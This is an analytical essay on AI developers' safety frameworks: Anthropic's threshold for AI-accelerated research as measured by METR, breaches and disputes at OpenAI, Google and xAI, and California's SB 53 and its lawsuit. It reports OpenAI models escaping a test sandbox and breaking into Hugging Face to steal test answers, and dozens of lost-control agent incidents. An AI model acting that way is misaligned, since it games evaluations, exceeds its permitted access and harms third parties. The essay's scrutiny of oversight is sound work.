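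On the same assumptions, if AI only doubled researchers' speed, algorithmic progress would be √2 ≈ 1.4 times as fast. Computing power would grow as before, so overall progress would be about (1 + 1.4)/2 = 1.2 times as fast.

Reports of very productive staff therefore do not settle whether Anthropic has met the threshold. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argued from this that coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though he noted that others at METR disagreed. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. That is close to Cotra's figure of ten, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

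### The filings and reports from August to November

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but had not yet doubled its pace. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, though ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that it did so with less conviction, partly because its models had saturated its best task-based tests. A test is saturated when models score so well that it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

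In the unredacted version, Anthropic was less sure that it was below the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must submit before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. Zinner compared this text with two later amendments. On November 2, Anthropic added that it had already missed such an acceleration. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, although it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

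METR published its two reports on November 5. One reviewed the August Risk Report's section on automated research, and the other assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work in October.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. In the system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. The next day, Anthropic amended its filing again to announce that it had met the threshold by the second route, because of its overall pace and what it expected from future models. It also removed the filing's sentence about not having designated any current model.

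The announcements of November 9 and 10 are consistent, since one concerns a single model and the other the trend across models. But someone who read only the system card could easily have concluded that Anthropic was still below the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

### How METR measured the pace

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

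The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how quickly scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how quickly they have risen since. It included unreleased models, and one of the dates it used was the day a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. A model can help build its successor for months before its public release, or without ever being released.

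| Measurement | Rate of progress, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's private August report, by METR's calculation | 1.97 |
| Index scores since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index scores, including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

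METR's 95% interval reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR said the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other developers do.

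The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in ability followed by the old rate of progress. That explanation no longer fits when the recent internal models are included. Anthropic's published estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 in a September system card to about 1.7 in a later one.

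METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

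Readers cannot check most of this. METR could publish its main conclusions but had to leave some of its reasons out of the public report, including forecasts for future models and, according to Mowshowitz, an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Cotra adds that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

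### A line inside the margin of error

Anthropic's estimate was 1.97, so its August statement that research had accelerated by less than a factor of two was literally correct. But a reader of that statement might imagine 1.3 or 1.6. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Because the threshold was exactly two, Anthropic could truthfully report that its estimate was below the threshold without disclosing how close it was.

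The estimate was also far too imprecise to show whether the true value was above or below the threshold of two. If we treat METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution around 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true value was above two. To show with 95% confidence that a true rate of 1.9 was below the threshold, METR would need an interval that extended only 0.1 above its estimate, not 0.9. Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so METR would need about 80 times as much data. No company produces new models that quickly, and more data would not settle which assumptions to use.

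The baseline is also a problem. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was slow for Anthropic, but the policy requires a comparison with the *fastest* extended period without significant help from AI. If Anthropic's fastest such period was 1.5 times as fast as METR's baseline, its progress would need to reach three times that baseline to meet the condition.

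The threshold also requires a comparison with the rate Anthropic would expect without AI. Taking the old rate as 1, the new rate is 1.9, an increase of 0.9. If AI supplied 80% of this increase, or 0.72, the rate without AI would have been about 1.18. The actual rate is only 1.6 times that. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, Anthropic would have to reach about 2.7 times its old rate before it was progressing twice as fast as it would have without AI. But progress without AI might have slowed as good ideas became harder to find, in which case the ratio is higher than 1.6.

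Informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings and Anthropic's policy and concluded that it already had. METR called it plausible that Anthropic had done so by July 15, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

Anthropic's policy does not specify what the company must do when the evidence is this uncertain. The threshold counts as met "if we determine" that it is, so it does not count as met when a measurement is inconclusive. If Anthropic had to act unless it could rule out a doubling, the passage in its private August report about plausibly exceeding a factor of two would have been enough to require action. Using a number makes the threshold much clearer, but the company can still choose how to treat inconclusive evidence.

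Better tests may not solve the problem soon. In late November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded from METR's evaluations of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### Meeting a threshold by forecast

Anthropic could declare the threshold met without a measurement above two because the policy allows it to "observe or expect" a doubling. This makes sense because test scores measure finished models, so they reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it is over. A company that waited for them would make its safety decisions too late.

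But a forecast is harder for other people to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when it would happen. If progress slowed in 2027, Anthropic could say that the models it meant had not arrived yet. Popper would have said that such a forecast rules out very little. Anthropic could have made it easier to test by publishing a range of index scores it expected its models to reach by a certain date.

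Because the threshold includes expectations, it also matters when Anthropic first expected a doubling. Anthropic had forecasts for future models before November 10, since METR saw some while working there. If an earlier forecast implied a doubling that met the other conditions, Anthropic could have declared the threshold met earlier. METR or a board member could compare the forecasts with the dates of the company's public statements. But even an early forecast would not prove a breach, because the policy sets no deadline for making a determination once Anthropic expects a doubling.

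Vagueness is less worrying when a company uses it to announce a danger than to deny one. But investors might see Anthropic's announcement as good news. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes AI that improves AI as the core of the company's business plan. According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), the November 2 amendment gave investors evidence of Anthropic's technical lead as well as a warning about safety constraints. Whether the announcement also hurt the company depends on what Anthropic then had to do.

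### What crossing the threshold required

Before February 2026, crossing a threshold could have obliged Anthropic to stop training, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the consequences range from duties with a deadline to recommendations that Anthropic has not promised to follow.

| Consequence | Status | What would break it |
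|---|---|---|
| The next Risk Report discusses whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the threshold | Duty | Omitting this, or publishing no report by mid-February 2027 |
| An outsider reviews the next Risk Report if it has significant redactions | Duty, if the report covers a "highly capable" model | Having no such review |
| Anthropic delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Duty, if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Going ahead despite that evidence |
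| Anthropic logs all critical AI development, does ambitious security research and improves its tests of models and safeguards | Company plan | Depends on where else Anthropic has promised it |
| Developers protect their models against the best-resourced states and malicious insiders | Recommendation to the industry | Nothing |

Anthropic lists its plans under the words "We will", which makes them look like firm promises at first. For example, it says it will keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It calls this "eyes on everything". It also says it will try to become better at finding jailbreaks than all participants in its established bug bounty programmes combined.

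But according to a footnote, the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere. Many of these plans are in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are not binding. The list also has no deadlines, so if Anthropic's logs were incomplete a year from now, it could say that it was still working on them. However, it would have to report any missed Roadmap goal in its next Risk Report.

The duty to bring in an outside reviewer has a different weakness, because it depends on whether a Risk Report covers a highly capable model. Anthropic defines this as a model that it concludes has crossed the research threshold, but it declared the threshold met because of its pace and its expectations, without saying that any existing model had crossed it. Read literally, the policy may let the company meet the threshold without having a highly capable model, so the next report might not need an outside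 review.

Anthropic may not read the policy this way. Its plans for this threshold mention external review, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand one anyway. Still, the definition fits the first route to the threshold (models become able to replace researchers) much better than the second (the overall pace doubles).

The duty to delay also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close. Mowshowitz considers METR's results consistent with what OpenAI has been saying about its own progress. If OpenAI is moving at a similar pace, Anthropic would have trouble finding that evidence, and the duty would not apply.

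### The delay and pause of November 30

Twenty days after declaring the threshold met, Anthropic announced it would delay training its next model and pause the general release of new frontier models. Amodei called these steps "voluntary and unilateral" and presented them as a demonstration of five principles he wants in legislation, which include slowing frontier development and setting speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He hopes to formalise the steps over time.

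The measures also differ from what the policy would have required. The duty to delay would end only when Anthropic had a strong argument for safety or no longer believed it had a significant lead. The training delay instead lasts at least six weeks, and Anthropic planned to begin in January. The release pause is meant to give the company time to improve its misuse filters, which address a different problem from automated research.

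An indefinite delay could be much more expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $895.4 billion in commitments for computing power and made an operating loss in the third quarter.

The evidence therefore suggests the measures came from a separate judgement. The closest match in the policy is Anthropic's statement that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which does not require it to pause.

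METR's findings, or the forecasts behind the November 10 announcement, may still have helped change Anthropic's position. In late October, Mowshowitz read the company's filing as saying that it would slow down only if the whole industry did, but a month later it was delaying a training run on its own. The speed limits Amodei proposes also address the danger that the threshold was meant to detect. Even so, if Anthropic had started training on schedule, the declaration alone would not have put it in breach.

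### Whether the check worked

On the favourable reading, outside scrutiny worked as intended. Anthropic gave METR unusual access, and METR published a figure of 1.97 and said that the company might already have crossed its threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. A company determined to avoid that conclusion could have cited the estimate below two, the wide margin of error or an argument about the baseline.

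It is hard to know how much METR contributed. Three days before METR published anything, Anthropic wrote that it might imminently meet the threshold. But METR's staff had been discussing the evidence with Anthropic's researchers since August, so they may have influenced that statement too. METR's effect on what the public knows is much clearer, because without its review readers would have had only the phrase "less than a factor of 2" and no way to tell how close the company's estimate was.

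On the critical reading, Anthropic could be candid because the declaration required it to do so little. Karnofsky had predicted that the company would describe risks more honestly once an unwelcome finding no longer forced it to stop. The November declaration supports this prediction, but the August report counts somewhat against it. By August the policy no longer required an automatic pause, yet Anthropic's public account was still more confident than its private report.

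Both readings can be right. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have made the same declaration if the declaration had meant halting its research for a year. Because the true figure was so close to two, the company could have declined to make it without saying anything false, and METR could not have proved the company wrong.

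## Breaches found so far, and what the law does with them

Some events do count as failures under these frameworks, because a company has already found that it broke its own. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four instances where it "fell short of meeting the full letter of its requirements".

### What Anthropic admitted in 2024

| What version 1.0 called for | What Anthropic did | How it changed the rule |
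|---|---|---|
| New tests every three months | Finished the latest round three days late | Allowed six months, and clarified how to count them |
| Particular tasks for testing whether a model can work autonomously | Used other tasks without amending the policy | Removed an ambiguity about whether a substitution needs an amendment |
| Serious effort to draw out a model's abilities | Left out basic techniques in some tests | Replaced a fixed share of computing power with a general standard, and began tracking gaps |
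| A sixfold safety buffer | Did not design its tests in one area to establish the buffer | Dropped the figure |

Checking dates was enough to recognise the first shortfall, and comparing two lists of tasks was enough to recognise the second. Anthropic's staff had already recorded the missing techniques in an internal report, and they knew that they had relied on observation and rough predictions for the buffer. An outsider could have discovered little of this without the company's test records.

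Anthropic defended each departure. It said the three days gave its teams time to improve their methods, and the new tasks better measured whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours, which was the ability the policy was meant to address. It judged that none of the four departures had made its models meaningfully less safe. These explanations are believable. Anthropic also called the old wording on the first two points ambiguous, so it admitted those two only partly at most, but it could have kept quiet about all four.

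The company concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better. Unlike better tracking, which changes what staff do, more flexibility prevents breaches by changing what counts as one. For example, a round of tests finished three months and three days after the previous one would be almost three months early under the new interval.

Anthropic's four admissions disprove the claim that frameworks can never be shown to fail. They don't disprove the weaker claim that more serious failures can't be shown, because all four concerned testing procedure. None involved releasing a model that the policy required Anthropic to hold back, a breach that would have been much more expensive to avoid and much more embarrassing to admit.

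### Late reports from Google and xAI

Outsiders found the next cases by checking dates. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. In an open letter that August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Google said that the March version was experimental and that the company publishes reports when a model becomes generally available. The disagreement was therefore about whether opening an experimental model to the public counts as a release.

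xAI's lateness left less to argue about. When it published its draft framework in February 2025, it promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that follows AI companies, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed. xAI published the final text in August. In between, it released a new model, Grok 4, without a safety report, and supplied one the following month. The missed deadline was an unmistakable breach, and it cost xAI some criticism.

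### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project brought a harder case, in which it and OpenAI disagreed about what a clause meant. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework attaches several safeguards to that level. Some protect OpenAI when its staff use the model on a large scale, in case it deceives them, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of going ahead without those protections.

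OpenAI replied that the protections were not required. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring them for every internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. It said it had meant to require them only when such a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this ability.

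The whole case depended on that condition. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its monitoring of internal use checked the model's activity only after the fact, so it could not prevent harm as adequate internal safeguards would need to.

Popper would have allowed people to change a definition if they said so and then treated the altered theory as new. OpenAI did say so, but it applied the altered rule to the release it was announcing, which is why the Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified the text beforehand. On the broad reading, using any High model widely inside the company without these safeguards is a breach, while on OpenAI's reading it is a breach only if the model is also highly autonomous, so OpenAI's reading forbids strictly less. If the broad reading was right, OpenAI reduced the rule's content in a note to a product document.

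Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. Neither he nor OpenAI is a neutral reader. OpenAI was accused of breaking a California law, and Encode, under an earlier name, was one of that law's sponsors, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company admitted it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, backed by its experts' judgement. Other results in its system card suggested that the model did have such autonomy. In simulated attacks on computer networks, it kept making coherent progress through long sequences of steps, which OpenAI said suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw it still making progress on hard hacking problems after tens of hours. The Midas Project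 added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

None of this proves that GPT-5.3-Codex could have worked unsupervised for long enough to do harm. But OpenAI treated the model as High for hacking without definitive evidence, because it could not rule the ability out, while for autonomy it took the absence of evidence as enough reason not to require the extra safeguards. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, it would have had a hard time avoiding them.

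The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack crossed a line

Critics got a much more dramatic example of long-range autonomy five months later, in July. During a cybersecurity test, two OpenAI models, one newly released and one still unreleased, escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI had committed in its framework to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…*, quoted several experts who thought the models had reached that level.

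Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached the Critical level, but he also saw how OpenAI might dispute this. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. OpenAI could say the models had not shown they could do this if the flaws used against Hugging Face were not of the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker control over the core of an operating system.

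That argument applies to only half of the definition. The other half, a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, does not depend on how severe the flaws are. To show that this half was not met, OpenAI would have had to argue that Hugging Face was not well defended or that the strategy was not new, and either might be true. Each qualifying word was presumably meant to make the threshold more exact, but it also gave the company another way to say that an event fell outside it.

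OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical, and promised a technical report instead. According to ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, the company announced in August that Astra might have reached the Critical level, using the same phrase about "all severity levels" that Johnston had picked out. Astra had played no part in the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the resulting pause as the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety.

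The clause did lead OpenAI to stop some work, so critics who thought it was empty were wrong about that. But it took effect when OpenAI reached its own finding about a model, whereas a public attack lasting days had not led the company to say whether the threshold applied.

### The missing risk tiers

The simplest accusation against OpenAI came in September 2026. In May, the company had committed to assess each new model for four dangers and assign it a tier from one to three for each. It made this commitment in its Frontier Governance Framework for complying with Californian and European law. The dangers are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which a model escapes human direction.

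The Midas Project then looked for the tiers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published none for its three major releases since May, the last of which was Astra. The company had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project pointed out that this framework does not include loss of control. OpenAI had no published rating for loss of control two months after its models had escaped from a test environment.

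Anyone can check whether the reports contain the tiers, without expertise in hacking or biology. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It could have assigned the tiers privately, which would have kept a promise to assign them but left open whether it owed the public the results. The case against OpenAI is strong on disclosure and weaker on whether it assigned the tiers at all.

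### Why precise documents produce more breaches

Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the cases above, and they also had the two highest scores in SaferAI's comparison of frameworks. These facts are probably related, because people can find a breach only when a company has made a commitment clear enough to check.

Suppose two companies are equally careful and each has a 95% chance of keeping any given promise in a year. One has made 20 promises that people can check and the other has made two. The chance that the first breaks at least one is

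1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

For the second company, the figure is about 10%. A newspaper that counted breaches would conclude that the first company was much less trustworthy, although the two behave identically. Watchdogs also spend more time on the best-known companies, and a company that reviews its own conduct and publishes the results, as Anthropic did, will look worse than one that never checks. A fairer measure would divide the number of breaches by the number of promises that anyone could have checked.

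Researchers have tried something similar with an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that major AI companies made to the White House in 2023. These covered subjects such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 companies on a detailed rubric, using only what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The average for securing model weights was 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

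A zero here means that a company had shown no public evidence, so a firm with excellent security that published nothing about it would score the same as one with no security. The study therefore measures how far outsiders could confirm that companies had kept their commitments, which they mostly could not do for weight security. It also shows why counting accusations is a poor way to rank companies, since the company at the top of this table is the one the Midas Project has accused most often.

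### What changes when the promise is law

All the promises in these early cases were voluntary. Most efforts to manage AI risk still are, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal duties (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). California has regulated the frameworks themselves most directly. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires AI developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits them from making misleading statements about whether they have done so.

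Companies, not the state, decide how much risk is acceptable. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Johnston told Fortune, and he has said the law sets a very low floor. But the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how serious it is.

The law also means that the company no longer has the final say on what its framework requires. When a framework is voluntary, OpenAI can say that a clause is ambiguous and explain what it meant, and nobody can overrule it. Under SB 53, the attorney general could ask a judge to decide what the clause required on the day of the release. As of early December 2026, no court was known to have interpreted a safety framework this way, so it is unclear whether judges would defer to a company's account of what it meant.

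The state also receives information that the public does not. A large developer must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services its assessment of the catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The developer generally has 15 days to report an incident in which it loses control of a model and people are injured, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An employee may be the only person who knows that a company privately believed a model was unsafe. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a problem can sue, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* says the company may then have to pay their legal fees.

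### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. He sued the company on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint describes about 700 AI agents attacking Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments and misled the public about its safety practices.

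But the case does not seem to be the first test of SB 53. On its opening page, the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older and broader laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general, so the argument could still rely partly on a breach of SB 53.

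These laws avoid the problems with the February complaint. To show public nuisance, the state has to prove that OpenAI endangered the public, not that a model had reached a threshold. To show deception, it can compare what OpenAI told people with what was happening. The state argues, for example, that OpenAI had assured the public that it kept its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. An assurance like that is too vague to serve as a threshold, but evidence can still contradict it.

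The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, anyone judging the company from its own publications knew of about a third of the incidents.

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the lawsuit's allegations. The two counts of incidents may also use different definitions.

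The state is asking for a small fine of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. It could instead count the number of people misled, for example, and reach a much larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to hand over any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it works under a court order. That order would matter more than the fines because it would give OpenAI duties that it had not written and could not revise.

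### Whether penalties make promises vaguer

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write rules that are hard to break. If each broken promise led to the maximum fine of $1 million, the invented company with 20 clear promises should expect to pay about $1 million a year, and the one with two about $100,000. The first could save most of the difference by changing "will" to "may" in 18 places, without changing how safe it is. Large developers could easily afford either sum, but their lawyers will also be thinking about investigations, lawsuits and headlines.

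Lawmakers can counter this by specifying what a framework has to contain. The three main laws do so to different degrees.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the framework must cover | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | How the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards, secures unreleased models, governs internal use and responds to incidents | $1 million per violation |
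| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025; the Act allows fines from August 2026 | Measurable tiers of risk and reasons for accepting a risk, for at least four named dangers | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 | Broadly the same subjects as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

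SB 53 requires a company to describe *how it approaches* each subject. The Assembly committee added the requirement to cover thresholds in 2025. A company therefore can't leave thresholds out, but one that wrote "our experts consider whether a model could significantly help an attacker" would have described an approach. The law ensures that a framework covers each subject, but does much less to ensure that anyone could show a company had broken its framework.

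The European rules require more. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they can show that they do so by following the voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that sign the safety chapter must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain why they consider a given level of risk acceptable. They still choose where to set the tiers, so a company could comply with the code by setting a threshold that is clear but far too high.

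No developer can have breached New York's law yet, because it is not in force. Once it is, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, which is much less time than California usually allows.

OpenAI's documents offer some evidence that legal liability doesn't only make companies vaguer. Its Frontier Governance Framework is in some ways stricter than its voluntary Preparedness Framework. It adds tiers, covers loss of control and makes no exception for what competitors do. It covers the same four dangers that the European code names, which suggests that requiring minimum content worked. The Midas Project could make its simplest accusation because OpenAI had written the Frontier Governance Framework.

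Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework for California, in December 2025, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. If SB 53 covers only the compliance framework, a company can put its most ambitious promises in the voluntary one and break them without violating the law. Fortune has already described the Preparedness Framework both ways, calling its commitments legally binding in February and the framework voluntary in July. The February complaint concerned a release three months before the Frontier Governance Framework existed, so a court hearing it would first have to decide which document applied.

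Keeping legally required frameworks separate from voluntary ones also makes it hard to blame the law for changes to the voluntary ones. Anthropic's staff had been discussing dropping its commitment to pause since January 2025, eight months before the governor signed SB 53. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, which might look like an attempt to escape liability, but it already had a different document in place to satisfy California.

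SB 53 still lets a company revise the document that binds it, but the company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. That is slightly more than a voluntary framework requires. A company that gave a false reason could face a penalty for misleading the public, but a weak reason seems to be enough if it is honest.

Legislators could remove the incentive to word a particular safeguard vaguely by writing it into the statute. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California for something like this. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing, and to meet stronger security standards throughout. If California adopted the rule, a company that trained a model without monitoring it would be breaking the law, however vaguely it had worded its own framework. Darren Kimura,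 who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that such rules might be necessary but would also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that could not afford them. OpenAI had warned the governor in 2025 that early-stage companies often cannot absorb compliance costs.

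## How a framework can stay flexible and still be open to failure

A law that names a particular safeguard is hard to evade but slow to change, and the safeguard may be useless by the time legislators revise the law. Companies have the same worry about their own frameworks, and they can reasonably argue that a strict rule written today may require the wrong thing next year.

### Why a fixed rule can go wrong

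One of Anthropic's security projects shows how quickly this can happen. In April 2026, the company set out to prototype "provable inference", a way to show that an answer came from a particular set of model weights rather than a tampered version. By October it had built the prototype, but it had also concluded that there were several ways to get the same assurance. It now calls the aim "inference verification", because the old name suggested a narrower approach than it needed. If Anthropic's policy had required provable inference by name, staff would have had to use that technique even if another worked better.

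For much the same reason, Anthropic stopped writing fixed lists of controls for future models. In October 2024 it replaced its detailed list of ASL-3 safeguards with a description of what they had to achieve. For more capable models, it now describes the kind of argument a developer should make and which attackers the argument should cover.

Some checks also turn out to be a waste of time. Anthropic promised to compare a sample of its training data with Claude's constitution, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. It did so and found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, so it stopped doing the check routinely. A later re-run found nothing either. Under a binding rule, staff would have had to keep doing it, perhaps instead of something more useful.

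The Frontier Model Forum adds that AI developers have to look for a much wider range of dangers than nuclear operators do, because a general-purpose model has no single use. Developers are also writing rules for models that do not exist yet. Aviation safety rules are more concerned with accidents, but AI developers also have to deal with people who deliberately get round protections, and a detailed public list of controls would help those people plan.

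Even a careful company will miss some of the places it needs to protect. When Anthropic discovered that its biological-weapons filters had been off for contractors, it admitted that its February Risk Report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web. A fixed list of places to protect written that month would probably have left those platforms out too.

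Finally, people can obey a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. Anthropic's old requirement to test every three months pushed its teams to run tests when they could have been improving them.

### Rules, standards and who applies them

Lawyers face a similar choice between rules and standards. A rule settles in advance what people must do, while a standard, such as "take reasonable care", leaves somebody to decide afterwards whether people met it.

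In 1927, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that a driver at a railway crossing who could not otherwise be sure whether a train was dangerously near had to stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, the Court abandoned that rule. Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out was often futile, because a train could arrive while the driver was returning to the vehicle, and sometimes dangerous. Juries could again decide whether a driver had been reasonably careful.

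Drivers could still lose their cases under this standard because other people applied it. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also set a standard, since they call for a "strong argument" that a model is safe. But for now the developer making the argument also judges it, as if drivers decided their own cases. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* makes this objection. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, which is one reason it wants third parties to decide.

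The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules are most worthwhile for situations that come up often, because lawmakers have to write them only once. Standards suit rare and varied situations. By this reasoning, companies have a good case for using a standard to decide whether an unprecedented model is safe. They have a weaker case for using one to decide how soon to fix a jailbreak or report a broken filter, because jailbreaks and broken filters are common.

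### When a young framework runs out of time

Lakatos's advice to be patient with new research programmes also helps the companies. The oldest framework is only three years old, and the company that wrote it could not have known in 2023 which parts would work. But Lakatos set no time limit, so a company could ask for patience indefinitely. It should say how long it needs and what it expects to have achieved by then.

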